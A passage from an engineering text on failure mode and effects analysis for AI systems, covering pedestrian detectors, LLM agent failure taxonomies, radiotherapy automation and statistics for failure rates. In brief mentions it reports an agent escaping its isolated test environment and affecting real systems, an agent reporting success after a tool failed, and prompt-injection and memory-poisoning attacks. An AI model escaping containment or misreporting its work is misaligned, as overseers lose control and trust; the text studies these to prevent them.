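| Gives a pedestrian the wrong class | other than | somebody standing still beside a post | expects no movement | brakes late if the person steps out | none |
| Puts a pedestrian in the wrong place | no close match | hills, feet hidden by a parked car | uses the wrong distance | brakes too late or unnecessarily | comparison with radar distance |
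| Marks a pedestrian late | late | somebody stepping out from behind a van | has too little distance left | hits the pedestrian at a higher speed | time limit on each image |
| Marks a pedestrian in some images only | intermittent | railings, trees | loses the person's path | brakes late or not at all | tracker remembers people for half a second |
| Gives a false marking a very high score | no close match | objects unlike the training images | does not wait for the radar | brakes for nothing and the car behind may hit it | none |

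The team fills in the effects columns as it did for the pressure sensor. Once it has written "marks a pedestrian late", it can trace the failure to a collision without knowing anything about neural networks. The possible design changes also differ from row to row. For a wrong class, the designers could make the controller brake for any solid object in the car's path, whatever its class. For a very high score, they could require the radar's confirmation every time, though the car would then respond more slowly to real pedestrians.

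Writing out each check shows what it misses. The time limit catches a slow chip, but not a detector that answers promptly and recognises the person only when she is ten metres away. The last row covers overconfidence because the controller is designed to use the detector's scores. If the controller ignored them, overconfidence would have no effect of its own and the team could delete the row.

This worksheet has a "where it is likely" column in place of the causes column in the sensor's worksheet. An engineer can check for corrosion by opening the connector, but to find out whether the detector misses people at night because the training images contained too few night scenes, the engineer has to add more night scenes and retrain the detector. Such failures of the training process need their own analysis. Darkness is not a cause in the way that corrosion is, because the detector still finds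 most people at night, but knowing the conditions of use at least helps the team decide where to test.

Dividing rows by condition can easily produce too many. With two levels of light, three kinds of weather, four degrees of obstruction and five kinds of pedestrian, the seven rows become 840. Molloy and McDermid warn of such a "combinatorial explosion" and analyse particular scenarios, recording the situation in its own column. A practical rule is to split a row only if the effect, the check or the remedy changes. Missed pedestrians at night and missed pedestrians behind vans should have separate rows, because a heat-sensing camera would help with the first and do little for the second. Separate rows can also be rated separately, which is useful when a failure is rare by day and common at night.

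### Language models and agents

A detector's output always has the same format, but a language model can produce any text. If it controls an agent (a system that uses tools to carry out tasks), it can also send messages, run programs or delete files. Researchers have produced many lists of what can go wrong, and two of them are broad enough to compare with an FMEA.

*Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists 15 failure modes in three groups. Reasoning failures include invented facts, self-contradiction and endless loops. Input and context failures include ambiguous prompts, conflicting instructions and hidden commands from an attacker. System and operational failures include calls to tools that do not exist, tool breakdowns and loss of accuracy from cutting costs.

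*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) comes closer to an engineer's worksheet. It divides failures into four levels: the technical component, the loop in which an agent plans and acts, the agent's conduct, and the network of agents and people around it. Its "AI-FMEA" table lists 12 failure modes, each with its level, typical causes, signals that could reveal it and possible controls.

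The table has no column for effects, although an FMEA has to cover effects as well as failure modes. A general list can reasonably leave them out because they depend on the application. An invented fact may be a nuisance in a first draft but fatal in a drug dose. A team using the table has to trace the effects in its own application before it can rate anything.

Both lists also mix failure modes with causes and conditions. By the definitions used for the sensor, only about seven of Vinay's 15 entries describe a way in which the model's output is wrong. The five input and context entries describe what goes into the model or what it loses from it. The last three are the failure of an outside tool, a communication breakdown between agents and a decision to save money. Some of the entries can be rewritten like this:

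| Entry | Listed by | What it describes | A possible failure mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous prompts | Vinay | a condition of the input | guesses the meaning without asking |
| External tool failure | Vinay | a failure of another component | reports success after the tool has failed |
| Drift | Pan and colleagues | a change in the conditions of use | applies a rule that is out of date |
| Brittleness | Pan and colleagues | a property of the model | answers differently when the question is reworded |
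| Memory poisoning | Pan and colleagues | an attack | acts on a false instruction stored earlier |

The wording of a failure mode affects what people do next. If the worksheet lists "ambiguous prompts" as the failure, the obvious response is to tell users to write more clearly. If it lists "guesses the meaning without asking", engineers can change how the system responds, then test the change by sending ambiguous requests and counting how often the system asks for clarification.

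The team should also separate failures that give an obvious sign of a fault from those that don't, as with the sensor's missing and stuck signals. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents treated an explicit tool error as a problem in 91.3 per cent of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 58.8 per cent.

The four levels help a team decide who should fix a problem, but one incident can appear at several of them. Pan and colleagues give the example of an agent in a security test that escapes its isolated environment, continues past the intended limits, affects real systems and reveals weak oversight of the test. A team that counted this as four failures would overstate how often the agent goes wrong. *AgentRx* (2026) avoids this by categorizing only the critical step of each failed run.

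Another of their examples shows why an application needs a written function for each part. A maintenance assistant retrieves an old version of a procedure, the language model presents it as current, and the technician follows it. Pan and colleagues observe that no individual component appears to have failed. But whether the search tool failed depends on the function the team wrote down for it. It worked if its function is "returns a relevant procedure", but if its function is "returns the procedure now in force", it failed, and the worksheet would have a row for that failure.

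Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) show in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* that the columns can be kept separate. They studied 385 faults from the public records of 40 agent software projects and made separate lists of fault types, symptoms and root causes. One entry links a wrong setting for the language model (the fault) to errors in exchanges with the model (the symptom) and unclear configuration rules (the root cause). They could then look for causes and symptoms that often occurred together.

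Of the faults in the study, 155 (about 40 per cent) were problems in the supporting infrastructure, such as incompatible software packages and poor error handling. Many rows on an agent's worksheet will therefore be ordinary software failures. The study probably understates the share of faults that come from the model, because developers are more likely to file a bug report about a crash than about a wrong answer.

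### Whether a list can be complete

The published list for a connector has three failure modes, and it is hard to think of a fourth. A list of the pedestrian detector's error types can also be complete. The detector can miss a real pedestrian or mark one who isn't there, and otherwise a marking can be wrong only in its class, position, time or score. "Intermittent" describes a pattern of such errors over several images. However, the team cannot list all the conditions that produce these errors, such as the wheelchairs that nobody thought to include.

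Free text has no fixed set of parts to check in this way. A team could divide a language model's failures into "no answer", "late answer" and "wrong answer", and that list would be complete, but the "wrong answer" row would be as uninformative as the single row for the detector. More specific rows are more useful, but more failures may fit none of them. *ProbeAgent* (2026) reports 1,244 explained agent failures that yielded 536 different descriptions, or little more than two failures per description. A list that is still growing this quickly is probably not close to complete.

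Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, argue that a list of failure modes written before anyone has observed the system cannot be complete. Some failures depend on the roles of the system's agents, and others depend on the subject matter, as when the numbers in a physics derivation agree but the derivation breaks a physical law. Their software builds a list for each system from records of its runs. Among the lists for six subject areas, an average pair shared 14 per cent of the entries found on either list.

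That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two antibiotic teams' lists had an overlap of only 0.20 by the same measure, although both teams had analysed the same process. Some of the difference between the six lists may therefore come from how people or programs divide and name failures. A general list can also be nearly as useful as a tailored one. A programming agent solved 70 per cent of a set of tasks when Cemri and colleagues gave it their tailored list, 68 per cent with MAST, their earlier general list of 14 failure modes, and 60 per cent with free-text criticism of its attempts.

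Stronger evidence comes from attempts to apply MAST to other systems. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that belong to different owners and keep their information private. Some of their failures have no equivalent in MAST, such as when agents never discover another agent's useful capability. Three MAST modes, including loss of the shared conversation history, cannot arise when each agent keeps its own history. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three case studies, one of which does not fit any single MAST entry. Changing how agents are connected can therefore introduce failures that a list omits and rule out some that it includes.

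Relying only on a team's own observations is risky too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an early list that omitted the failure modes that dominated the project's own records, even though public lists covered related categories. It is probably best to start with a public list, rewrite its entries as failure modes, then read records of real runs and add what is missing.

The team can also estimate how much its list has missed by checking a random sample of failures from recent use. If all 100 failures in a sample fit existing rows, the team can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 per cent of failures in those conditions are of an unlisted kind. The estimate applies only to that version of the system and that operational profile. It does not measure severity, so the unlisted failures could include the worst one.

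The worksheet should therefore have a final row for any other wrong output, with controls that work even if nobody predicted the error. Pan and colleagues recommend giving an agent only the permissions its task requires and putting the check on its actions outside its control. An agent without permission to delete customer records cannot delete them by mistake, even if the team never listed that mistake.

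## Analysing the process that builds or uses the model

A process FMEA takes as its items the steps that produced the model. The developers of a pedestrian detector, for example, collect images, draw boxes around the people in them, train several versions of the network and choose one to install in the car. They carry out these steps one at a time, so the FMEA team can list them, and an engineer can go back and check whether each was done properly. The team can therefore write an ordinary worksheet, even though the finished detector is wrong on some share of its inputs and nobody can list every condition in which it will miss a pedestrian.

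The same approach works for the steps in which people use a model. If software outlines a tumour on a scan and a doctor checks the outline, the doctor's check is a step that can fail, no matter who built the software.

### Eleven steps for building a model

Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing The ML FMEA*, adapt the car industry's process FMEA to machine learning. Most of them work for the self-driving vehicle company Torc Robotics, and one works for TÜV Rheinland, which tests and certifies products. They divide the building of a model into eleven steps and list several failures for each, including these:

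| Step | What the developers do | A possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect data requests | define the problem and the data it needs | the request leaves out necessary data |
| 2. Collect data | gather the data from sensors or other sources | the data does not match the request |
| 3. Ingest data | bring all the data into one store | delays make the data out of date |
| 4. Validate data | check that the data is complete and correct | corrupt data gets into training |
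| 5. Preprocess data | clean the data and convert it for the model | wrong scaling distorts the data |
| 6. Train model | choose a type of model and train it | the model fits its training data too closely |
| 7. Tune model | adjust the training settings | poor settings make the model less accurate |
| 8. Analyse model | study the model's errors | the team relies on a single measure |
| 9. Deploy model | move the model to the computer it will run on | the team cannot go back to the old version |
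| 10. Validate model | test the model on data it has not seen | the test data does not represent real use |
| 11. Analyse model feedback | follow the model's performance in use | nobody notices that it is getting worse |

Most columns of the worksheet come unchanged from an ordinary process FMEA, including the effect, the three ratings, the RPN, the recommended action and the person responsible. Schmitt and colleagues adapted and filled in the other four columns, which contain the step, the failure mode, the possible causes and the current controls. They put this template on GitHub so that other companies can adapt it to their own way of building models.

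Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) write in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* that developers of machine-learning products rarely use FMEA or STPA because the methods depend on experienced safety engineers and take a lot of work. A worksheet with prewritten rows should help with both problems, although a busy team may accept the rows without discussing them.

### From a missing value to a missed pedestrian

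The template has these three rows for the preprocessing step:

| Guide word | Failure mode | Possible cause | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | insufficient data preprocessing | poor handling of missing values introduces biases | standardise the cleaning procedures |
| Incorrect | insufficient data preprocessing | incorrect scaling distorts relationships in the data | automate feature engineering |
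| Too little | insufficient data preprocessing | inadequate feature engineering makes the model perform worse | document the transformations |

The first row could apply to the pedestrian detector. Suppose each training image comes with a record of the camera's settings, and the camera often fails to record the exposure time in the dark. A cleaning script deletes every image with an incomplete record. The developers start with 90,000 day images and 10,000 night images, and the script deletes 2,000 of the day images and 6,000 of the night images (illustrative figures). Night images fall from 10 per cent of the training set to 4.3 per cent (4,000 out of 92,000). Training finishes without an error message, and the detector misses more people at night than it would have with the full set.

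The control in the template requires developers to document how they treat missing values and to follow the same procedure every time. That would not help if the procedure were to delete any image with missing values. A better control would also require them to count the day and night images before and after cleaning. They could do this in minutes, and it is a much more specific task than "improve the detector at night".

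Analysing the process can also keep a team from fixing the wrong thing. A team that saw only the poor test results might order more night images, and the script would delete most of those too. At Torc's online presentation *The ML FMEA Virtual Event* in June 2025, one of the method's designers gave a similar example, in which engineers may decide to improve the training data when they already have the right data and the real fault is systematic mistakes in the labels.

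The other two rows are weaker. Automating feature engineering (choosing or calculating a model's inputs) would not correct a wrong scaling factor. Documenting the transformations helps somebody find a mistake later but does not prevent it.

The heading of the failure mode column is also confusing, because it refers to failures of the model, while "insufficient data preprocessing" is a failure in the developers' work. The team can avoid this by writing out the whole chain: the script deletes night images, the detector misses more people at night, and the car does not brake for them. Missing more people at night is then an effect in the process worksheet and a failure mode in the detector's worksheet. The team can take the severity rating from the analysis of the whole car, as the designers recommended at the event.

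### The 2026 additions

The 2025 paper was conceptual, and Schmitt and colleagues wrote that the method still needed a proof of concept. By June 2025, Torc had been applying the method to one of its own models for several months. *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) then added two stages to the original eleven and presented applications in autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots.

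The first addition, "Step Zero", covers defining the problem and doing a hazard analysis of the whole system. In the 2025 version, a clear problem definition appeared only as a control against incomplete data requests. At the event, the designers warned that using the worksheet without a separate hazard analysis would be problematic. A team that skipped this analysis could follow every later step and still build a detector for the wrong task, such as one that finds people standing in the road but not people lying in it.

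The second addition is a step for constructing the ground truth or the reward signal. Ground truth is the labels that developers treat as correct answers, and a reward signal is the score that a model is trained to increase through trial and error. Labelling deserves its own step because labelling mistakes can both cause errors and hide them. Suppose staff follow instructions not to mark pedestrians who are more than half hidden. The detector learns to ignore these people. If staff label the test images the same way, the test counts these misses as correct, and the measured miss rate stays low.

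The 2026 paper also introduces new criteria for severity, occurrence and detection, because the usual ones proved ambiguous for machine-learning work. For example, it is hard to say how often developers choose the wrong type of model if they make that choice only once per project.

The two applications are evidence that developers can use the method outside a single company's trucks or cars, and the new criteria suggest that using it exposed some of its weaknesses. The applications are much weaker evidence that the method makes models safer. The paper's abstract calls the method "proven", but it gives no count of the faults teams found and no comparison with models built without the method. The people who report the results also designed the method.

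### FMEAs of automated radiotherapy planning

Hospitals have published more detailed analyses of how people use automated tools. Before radiotherapy, staff scan the patient, outline the tumour and nearby organs, and plan the beams. Software can now do much of the outlining and planning.

In *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment*, Kisling, Johnson and colleagues (2019) analysed the use of the Radiation Planning Assistant, a tool their group had developed, in treating cervical cancer. They divided the work, from the scan to the doctor's approval of the plan, into 30 steps and identified 68 failure modes with 113 possible causes. This version of the tool found the pelvic bones by matching the scan to scans that already had outlines, so it was not a neural network. But like a trained model, it worked for most patients and failed for some,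 and the team could count its failures on about 500 earlier scans.

The row with the highest RPN, 504, concerned three markers on the patient's skin that show where the beams should meet. The software could pick the wrong point if the scan contained other objects, such as wires, that resembled the markers. The next two rows, with 420 each, were software errors in shaping the beams. The fourth row, with 300, was a doctor's failure to review the plan thoroughly.

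The team then rated the failures again, assuming that clinics would use additional checks. For example, a second algorithm would look for the markers in a different way, the software would compare the plan with expected values, and staff would answer specific questions about it. The average RPN fell from 91 to 68, and the number of rows with an RPN of 200 or more fell from 15 to 7. With the checks, three of the ten highest rows were in the fully automatic part of the work, down from six, and five of the ten were due to human error.

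These improvements are estimates. The team agreed on whether each check would be very, moderately or somewhat effective against a failure, and assumed that 20, 50 or 80 per cent of cases, respectively, would still go unnoticed. The wires still ranked highest, with an RPN of 315, partly because they could also cause errors in the second algorithm.

Nealon and colleagues later found 290 failure modes in a tool for automated outlining and planning. According to *Clinical adoption of deep learning target auto-segmentation for radiation therapy*, the largest group concerned the steps in which staff edit, review and upload the outlines. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* reports that the team reduced the risks by changing the software's interface, the checks and user training.

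*Multicentre prospective risk analysis of a fully automated radiotherapy workflow* (De Kerf, Barragan-Montero and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from eight European centres that rated a fully automated workflow ending with a manual review. The centres considered the manual review and the automatic outlining the riskiest steps. The failure modes with the highest scores were inadequate review, use of the software for cases it was not meant for, and departures from the protocol while preparing the patient. The centres also worried that staff who seldom made plans themselves would lose the skill to judge them. The workflow was hypothetical, so the ratings are predictions by experienced staff rather than records of actual failures.

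Reviewing is harder when staff have to adjust a plan while the patient lies on the treatment table. *Failure modes and effects analysis for clinical implementation of online adaptive radiotherapy* found the most consistent weaknesses where people work with computers, particularly under time pressure.

A count of software and human causes depends partly on how a team classifies accidents that involve both, so these rankings don't show that the software is safer than the staff. For example, if the software draws a bad outline and a doctor approves it, the accident requires both failures, but the team can enter it under "automatic outlining" or "manual review".

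### Whether reviewers catch the errors

A worksheet for an AI tool often relies on a person who checks its output. Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, show how this works in a simple medical imaging process. A scanner produces an image, a model analyses it, and doctors interpret the result and choose the treatment. The model is just one step, with three possible causes of a faulty prediction. The ratings are illustrative:

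| Cause | Occurrence | Severity | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Improper input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Model is not robust | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |

In the third row, Mercolli and colleagues assume that the model is unreliable and nobody will notice its errors. They then draw a fault tree, in which the model leads to a wrong treatment only if its output is faulty and the doctors don't notice. If the doctors check well, the team can give the row a better detection rating. Changing it from 10 to 2 would reduce the RPN from 240 to 48 without changing the model.

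Mercolli and colleagues conclude that even an unreliable model can be part of a safe process, though they recommend more than one safeguard. Their approach lets a hospital analyse the risk without first understanding how the model works. But the lower rating is justified only if the doctors notice most of the errors.

*Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* (Court, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) tested a review of this kind by planting errors. A prototype of the Radiation Planning Assistant made plans for 20 prostate cancer patients, and five medical physicists reviewed them. For five of the patients, the researchers had entered a wrong dose, a wrong margin or both. The margin is a border around the target that allows for movement and imprecise positioning.

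The physicists found 80 per cent of the wrong doses and raised no false alarms about the correct ones. They did much worse with the margins. Two physicists never commented on them and missed all four errors. The other three found every error but accepted only 2, 5 and 10 of the 16 correct plans. Together they raised 43 alarms about margins, of which 12 were justified. Writing "non-standard margin" in the name of the outline or adding another outline for comparison did not help.

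The errors were hard to see because each plan delivered the required dose to the incorrect target that the software had been given. For the correct prostate target, the dose that reached at least 98 per cent of the volume fell from a median of 59.0 to 56.2 gray, below the required 57.

The experiment was small, all five physicists worked at the same institution, and the planted errors were data entry mistakes rather than wrong model outputs. But it measured how often reviewers miss a particular failure, which the FMEAs of these tools did not. It also shows that a single detection rating for "physics review" would be misleading, because the same physicists found most of the wrong doses but could not reliably judge the margins.

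Court and colleagues first propose filling in each hospital's standard margins automatically, so that users seldom have to type them. They would also warn anyone who changes a margin that later reviewers may not catch a mistake. Both measures apply when the user enters the data, before anyone has to find an error in a finished plan.

### What a good process cannot guarantee

Process analysis gives developers tasks they can complete, such as keeping an independent test set, making sure they can reinstall the previous version, and stopping the model from learning while it is in use. Safety assessors already know how to read a process FMEA, and some AI safety standards call for one. At the event, one of the designers said that developers and assessors often misunderstand each other and that the worksheet gives them a common language. If a detector fails on the road, the team can also search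 the worksheet's rows for the step that went wrong.

The method's main assumption is less secure. The designers described a model as a by-product of its process and said that a quality process would produce a quality model. This is reasonable in a brake disc factory, because engineers know how thick a disc should be and how the machine settings affect its thickness. But nobody can calculate how many more pedestrians a detector will miss if its training set loses 6,000 night images, so the developers have to retrain the detector and test it.

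Developers can also follow normal good practice and still get a model with serious weaknesses. Mercolli and colleagues trained a network of a standard design to outline the liver, using scans of 131 patients. It performed well on test images. They then altered one test image with tiny pixel changes, calculated to increase the network's error most. A person would hardly notice the difference, but the network's outline was clearly worse. Training on such altered images can make a model more robust, but it takes more computing and can reduce accuracy on ordinary images. A developer who adds this step therefore has to decide whether errors on altered images matter more than errors on ordinary ones.

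Many of the template's rows also restate good practice as a failure. "Lack of feedback" has "feedback loops" as its control, and the remedy for poor tuning is systematic tuning. Experienced developers will learn little from these rows. A team can make them more useful by describing what could go wrong in its own project, as in these illustrative entries for the pedestrian detector:

| Failure in the template | Control in the template | A more specific failure | A more specific control |
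|---|---|---|---|
| the test set is unrepresentative | test in the real world | all the test drives took place in summer | include a set number of winter nights |
| the team relies on a single metric | use several metrics | the average miss rate hides the rate at night | set separate limits for day and night |
| lack of feedback | feedback loops | the car saves images only when it brakes automatically, so it saves none of the pedestrians it fails to brake for | also save images when the driver brakes hard |

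A company that buys a finished model can't analyse most of the steps that produced it. Mercolli and colleagues do not expect makers of medical software to disclose their products fully, so they recommend that makers document how they tested the model's robustness. Each hospital would then run its own test set, including corrupted and deliberately altered images, at regular intervals and after every software update. The hospital can analyse how this testing might fail. For example, staff could forget to run the tests after an update, or use images from a scanner the hospital no longer uses.

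The practical test for FMEA, in which several teams look for a flaw they have not been told about, would also suit the ML FMEA. Researchers could hide faults such as a batch of wrong labels or a script that deletes night images, and have half the teams work without the template. They could then retrain the model without each fault to measure how much it had affected the error rate.

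## Rating how often a model fails and whether anyone notices

The pedestrian detector's worksheet has seven rows but no ratings yet. No handbook lists failure rates for detectors, so the team has to measure how often each failure happens and how often it goes unnoticed.

### An error rate belongs to a model and its use

A sensor's failure rate is the number of breakdowns per unit of time. The detector's error rate is the share of inputs for which its output is wrong, so the error rate depends on the operational profile.

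Suppose the detector misses 0.1 per cent of pedestrians by day and 2 per cent on rainy nights, and ignore all other conditions (illustrative figures). If 1 per cent of encounters happen on rainy nights, the overall miss rate is

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 2% = 0.119%

If 10 per cent of encounters happen on rainy nights, the rate more than doubles, to 0.29 per cent, even though the model has not changed. Selling the car in a wetter country could be enough to cause this.

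The same arithmetic applies to ordinary software. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, writes the probability that a program fails on its next task as

Σ P(x) × F(x)

where P(x) is the share of tasks of type x, and F(x) is 1 if the program fails on that type and 0 if it doesn't. The program determines F, but its users determine P. For a trained model, F(x) is usually a rate between 0 and 1, like the 2 per cent for rainy nights.

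How often a model fails depends on the mix of questions it is asked. Zhao gives the example of the language model GPT-4o, which scored 90.9 per cent on one reading test and 55.2 per cent on another. A user whose questions came equally from both tests would get a right answer about 73 per cent of the time. If nine-tenths of the questions came from the easier test, the figure would be about 87 per cent.

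The number of known faults is an even worse guide. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure about once every 5,000 years. Removing 100 such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many.

A team can't take an occurrence rating directly from a test set that engineers have filled with difficult images. Such a set is good for finding failures, but difficult conditions are far more common in it than on the road. The team has to calculate a failure rate for each condition and weight it by how often the condition occurs in use.

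Those weights are uncertain too. If a log of 200 encounters contains 2 on rainy nights, the true share could plausibly be from 0.1 to 3.6 per cent, which puts the detector's overall miss rate between 0.10 and 0.17 per cent. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) describes a method that estimates failure rates separately for each type of task and combines them over a range of plausible mixes. In an FMEA, the team can avoid part of the problem by giving rainy nights their own row, because the rate in that row stays valid when the share of rainy nights changes.

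### Per image, per encounter or per hour

If the detector processes 20 images a second and makes a false marking in only 0.01 per cent of them, it still makes one about every eight minutes. For false markings, a rate per hour of driving is therefore more useful to the team than a rate per image.

The most useful unit for counting missed pedestrians is the encounter. Missing a pedestrian in a single image does no harm if the software keeps tracking them, so the team could count an encounter as a failure only if the detector did not mark the pedestrian in time for the car to stop.

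The wrong denominator can make a dangerous failure look very rare. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) uses a hypothetical log of a safety monitor that repeatedly decides whether to override a self-driving car. In 50,000 decisions, the monitor twice fails to intervene when it should, a rate of 0.004 per cent. But most of those decisions probably involved no danger. If only 200 of them called for an intervention (an illustrative figure), the monitor missed 1 per cent of those.

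Salako and Muhammad also found that analysts can draw dangerously optimistic conclusions from a log that doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure, even when they try to use it cautiously. A team with separate rows for missed and false markings should therefore log the two separately.

Some errors are hard to classify even with a good log. If a car brakes and nobody gets hurt, that doesn't prove braking was necessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened if the car hadn't braked, usually in a simulation, and the answer depends on how the simulated people and cars behave.

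### What a test without misses can support

If the detector finds every pedestrian in a test of n encounters, the observed miss rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. If the true rate is p and the encounters are independent, the chance of a test without misses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent, which is approximately 3/n. A test of 3,000 encounters without a miss therefore supports a claim that the miss rate is at most about 1 in 1,000.

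Each miss raises the bound:

| Misses | Bound with 300 encounters | Bound with 3,000 | Bound with 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.10% | 0.010% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.16% | 0.016% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 0.21% | 0.021% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 0.35% | 0.035% |

These numbers also help a company plan how many conversations to test. Zhao gives the example of a claim that, for a stated group of customers and a stated version of a customer-support model, the upper bound on serious failures per billing dispute is below 2.5 per cent. To support this claim, the company would need 119 independent conversations with no serious failures, or 188 with only one.

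Some engineers use a Bayesian estimate instead. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind BMW's first eyes-off driving system, which works in motorway traffic jams. It estimates a miss rate as (misses + 1) / (encounters + 2). In its example, three sensors miss a pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 encounters, so the estimates are about 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 per cent. (A later example in the paper misprints similar results as ten times smaller.) For the sensor with no misses, the 95 per cent upper bound would be 0.3 per cent, higher than the Bayesian estimate because the bound is close to the worst plausible rate, while the estimate is an average over the plausible rates. A worksheet needs to state which figure it contains.

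A large test can still provide little evidence about a rare condition. If the 3,000 encounters match the car's normal use, only about 30 of them will happen on rainy nights. A detector that misses 2 per cent of pedestrians on such nights would detect all 30 more than half the time. And 30 encounters without a miss support an upper bound on the miss rate of only 9.5 per cent. Lowering that bound to 2 per cent would take about 150 rainy-night encounters without a miss, so the team should test on rainy nights much more often than customers drive on them.

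Mistakes in the test labels also limit how low a miss rate a test can support, because they can hide a detector's misses. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) reports that a check of corrected pedestrian labels for KITTI, a public set of driving images, found two people still missing from the labels, or about 0.5 per cent of the 379 pedestrians. A test based on these labels can't support a claimed miss rate of 0.1 per cent, however many images it includes. Staged encounters on a test track avoid this problem because the team knows where every dummy stands.

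### Many images of few pedestrians

The 3/n bound holds only if the observations are independent. Suppose the team tests the detector on 3,000 images without a miss, but the images come from only 60 encounters. If the detector finds a man in one image, it will very probably find him in the next, taken a twentieth of a second later, so the 50 images from each encounter may be worth little more than one observation. With 60 observations, the upper bound is 4.9 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

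The true value of the test lies somewhere between these extremes. A common approximation for the effective number of observations is

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of images, m is the number per encounter, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between images of the same encounter, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones.

| Correlation (ρ) | Effective observations | Upper bound with no misses |
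|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 0.1 | 508 | 0.59% |
| 0.5 | 118 | 2.5% |
| 1 | 60 | 4.9% |

Even a weak correlation makes the bound almost six times higher.

Tests of language models have the same problem when several questions share a source. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents break EU law, uses 600 requests that are variations on 60 originals. It therefore reports both an ordinary standard error and a clustered one, which allows for similar results within each group. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this correction, which grows as the results within a group become more correlated. If they are perfectly correlated, the group counts as one observation.

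The correction does not work for a test without errors. A standard error is calculated from how much the scores vary, so if every score is perfect, it is zero with or without the correction, and the result looks completely certain. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the usual intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, and favours a Bayesian method that models the groups directly. More simply, the team testing the detector could count encounters instead of images. It should still look for groups among the encounters, since 60 pedestrians on the same street on the same evening are not 60 independent tests.

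### Counting failures on the road

Records from real driving need the same care with denominators and clusters. Pan and colleagues reanalysed 479 disengagements (exits from autonomous mode, not crashes) that four companies reported from tests of self-driving cars in California between December 2017 and November 2019.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Slope per month | Corrected standard error |
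|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −0.021 | 0.016 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −0.072 | 0.012 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −0.146 | 0.042 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.008 | 0.023 |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate, because its cars drove about 2.7 million miles while Zoox's drove fewer than 100,000. Ranking the companies by count alone would put them in the wrong order.

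Waymo's slope of −0.021 means that its disengagements per mile fell by about 2 per cent a month. Pan and colleagues first calculated the slope's standard error as if the disengagements were independent events, and got 0.011. That put the slope 1.9 standard errors below zero, which is borderline evidence of an improvement.

But Waymo's monthly counts varied more than independent events would. Their variance around the trend was 2.03 times the expected size, so the 224 disengagements carried about as much information as 110 independent ones. Pan and colleagues multiplied the standard error by the square root of 2.03, which raised it to 0.016. That left the slope only 1.3 standard errors below zero, so chance could easily explain it. The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI remained clear after the same correction.

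One possible reason for the extra variation is that disengagements cluster, as they could if roadworks on a regular route caused many in one month. Pan and colleagues also mention changes in the fleet and routes. Their correction widens the uncertainty but does not identify the cause.

A detector team could not copy these disengagement rates into its worksheet, because no disengagement is recorded if a car fails to detect a pedestrian and nobody takes over, and many disengagements have nothing to do with pedestrians.

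### Rates too low to test

Some safety requirements are so strict that no practical test could confirm them. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A computer that just met this requirement would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Even with 10,000 computers running at once, the first failure would take about 114 years on average.

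Fixing bugs during the test does not shorten it enough. Butler and Finelli used the debugging record of a real program to calculate that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

They noted an exception for systems that act rarely and that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. Testing emergency braking this way still requires a very large number of different encounters with pedestrians and a correct answer for each. The approach seems promising because real emergencies are rare and a computer can replay recordings of them at high speed, but replaying the same recordings adds no new encounters.

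Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from a different argument. If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, it has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 hours without failing. An engineer who concludes from that test that the program will probably run for a million hours without failing must have believed something close to that before the test.

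A good development process is weaker evidence of a good model than many companies assume. If a company has used the same method on n projects and all of them succeeded, Littlewood and Strigini estimate the chance of success on the next as (n + 1) / (n + 2). After five successes, this leaves a one in seven chance of failure. The estimate also assumes that the next project is similar to the earlier ones, which is often doubtful.

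IEC 61508 is a general international standard for safety-related electronic systems. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it recommends probabilistic testing but states that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

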